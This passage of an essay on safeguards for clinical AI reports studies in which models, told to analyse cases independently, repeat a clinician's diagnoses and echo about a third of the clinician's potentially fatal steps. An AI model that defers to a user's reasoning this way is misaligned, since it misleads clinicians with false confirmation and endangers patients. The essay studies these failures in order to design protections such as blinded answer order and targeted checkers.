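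There is little evidence that answering first makes physicians more accurate. One reason may be that the AI was given their answers. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A physician could easily mistake these repeated diagnoses for independent confirmation.

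In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. Models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to list the correct diagnosis when given a clinician's reasoning that omitted it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. On average, models also repeated 32.1% of the clinician's proposed steps that expert raters thought could cause death.

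Running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs reduced that figure to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models tested. But the simplest protection is to store the AI's answer before the AI receives the clinician's, and to show the stored answer to the clinician only after she has recorded her own.

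This arrangement is useful even if it does not improve accuracy, because every case produces an unaided human answer, an independent AI answer and a final decision. Once the correct diagnosis is known, the hospital can make the comparison that Khosravi and Huo want without repeating cases. However, in Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who followed the instructions took about a minute and a half longer per case when they answered first.

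### Reviewers who fail in different ways

Reviewers who do not work for the vendor lack an obvious incentive to approve its product, but no published trial seems to have tested whether they catch more errors. They can also make the same mistakes as one another. If they all read only the AI's summary, none of them could notice a drug it left out, whereas a pharmacist who checks the hospital clinic's own dispensing record might.

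Another response is to give the AI and the clinician different cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists who became no more accurate on average with AI assistance, because they gave its output too little weight. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, who led the team, proposed at the symposium that AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, using AI help only when they are unsure. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a similar framework, which would still need rigorous clinical validation.

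As with any system that refers cases to humans based on the AI's confidence, no human reviews the errors the AI makes confidently. If the prescribing AI were confident about all 100 hard errors, all 100 would reach patients, instead of 48.

An extra safeguard is most valuable when it catches errors that the others miss. A rule-based checker that blocked half of the hard errors and none of the easy ones would catch 25% of all errors and reduce the number reaching patients from 48 to 24. One that blocked every easy error and no hard ones would catch 50% but prevent no harm, because the other safeguards already catch the easy errors. Before buying either checker, a hospital should test it on the errors that its reviewers miss.
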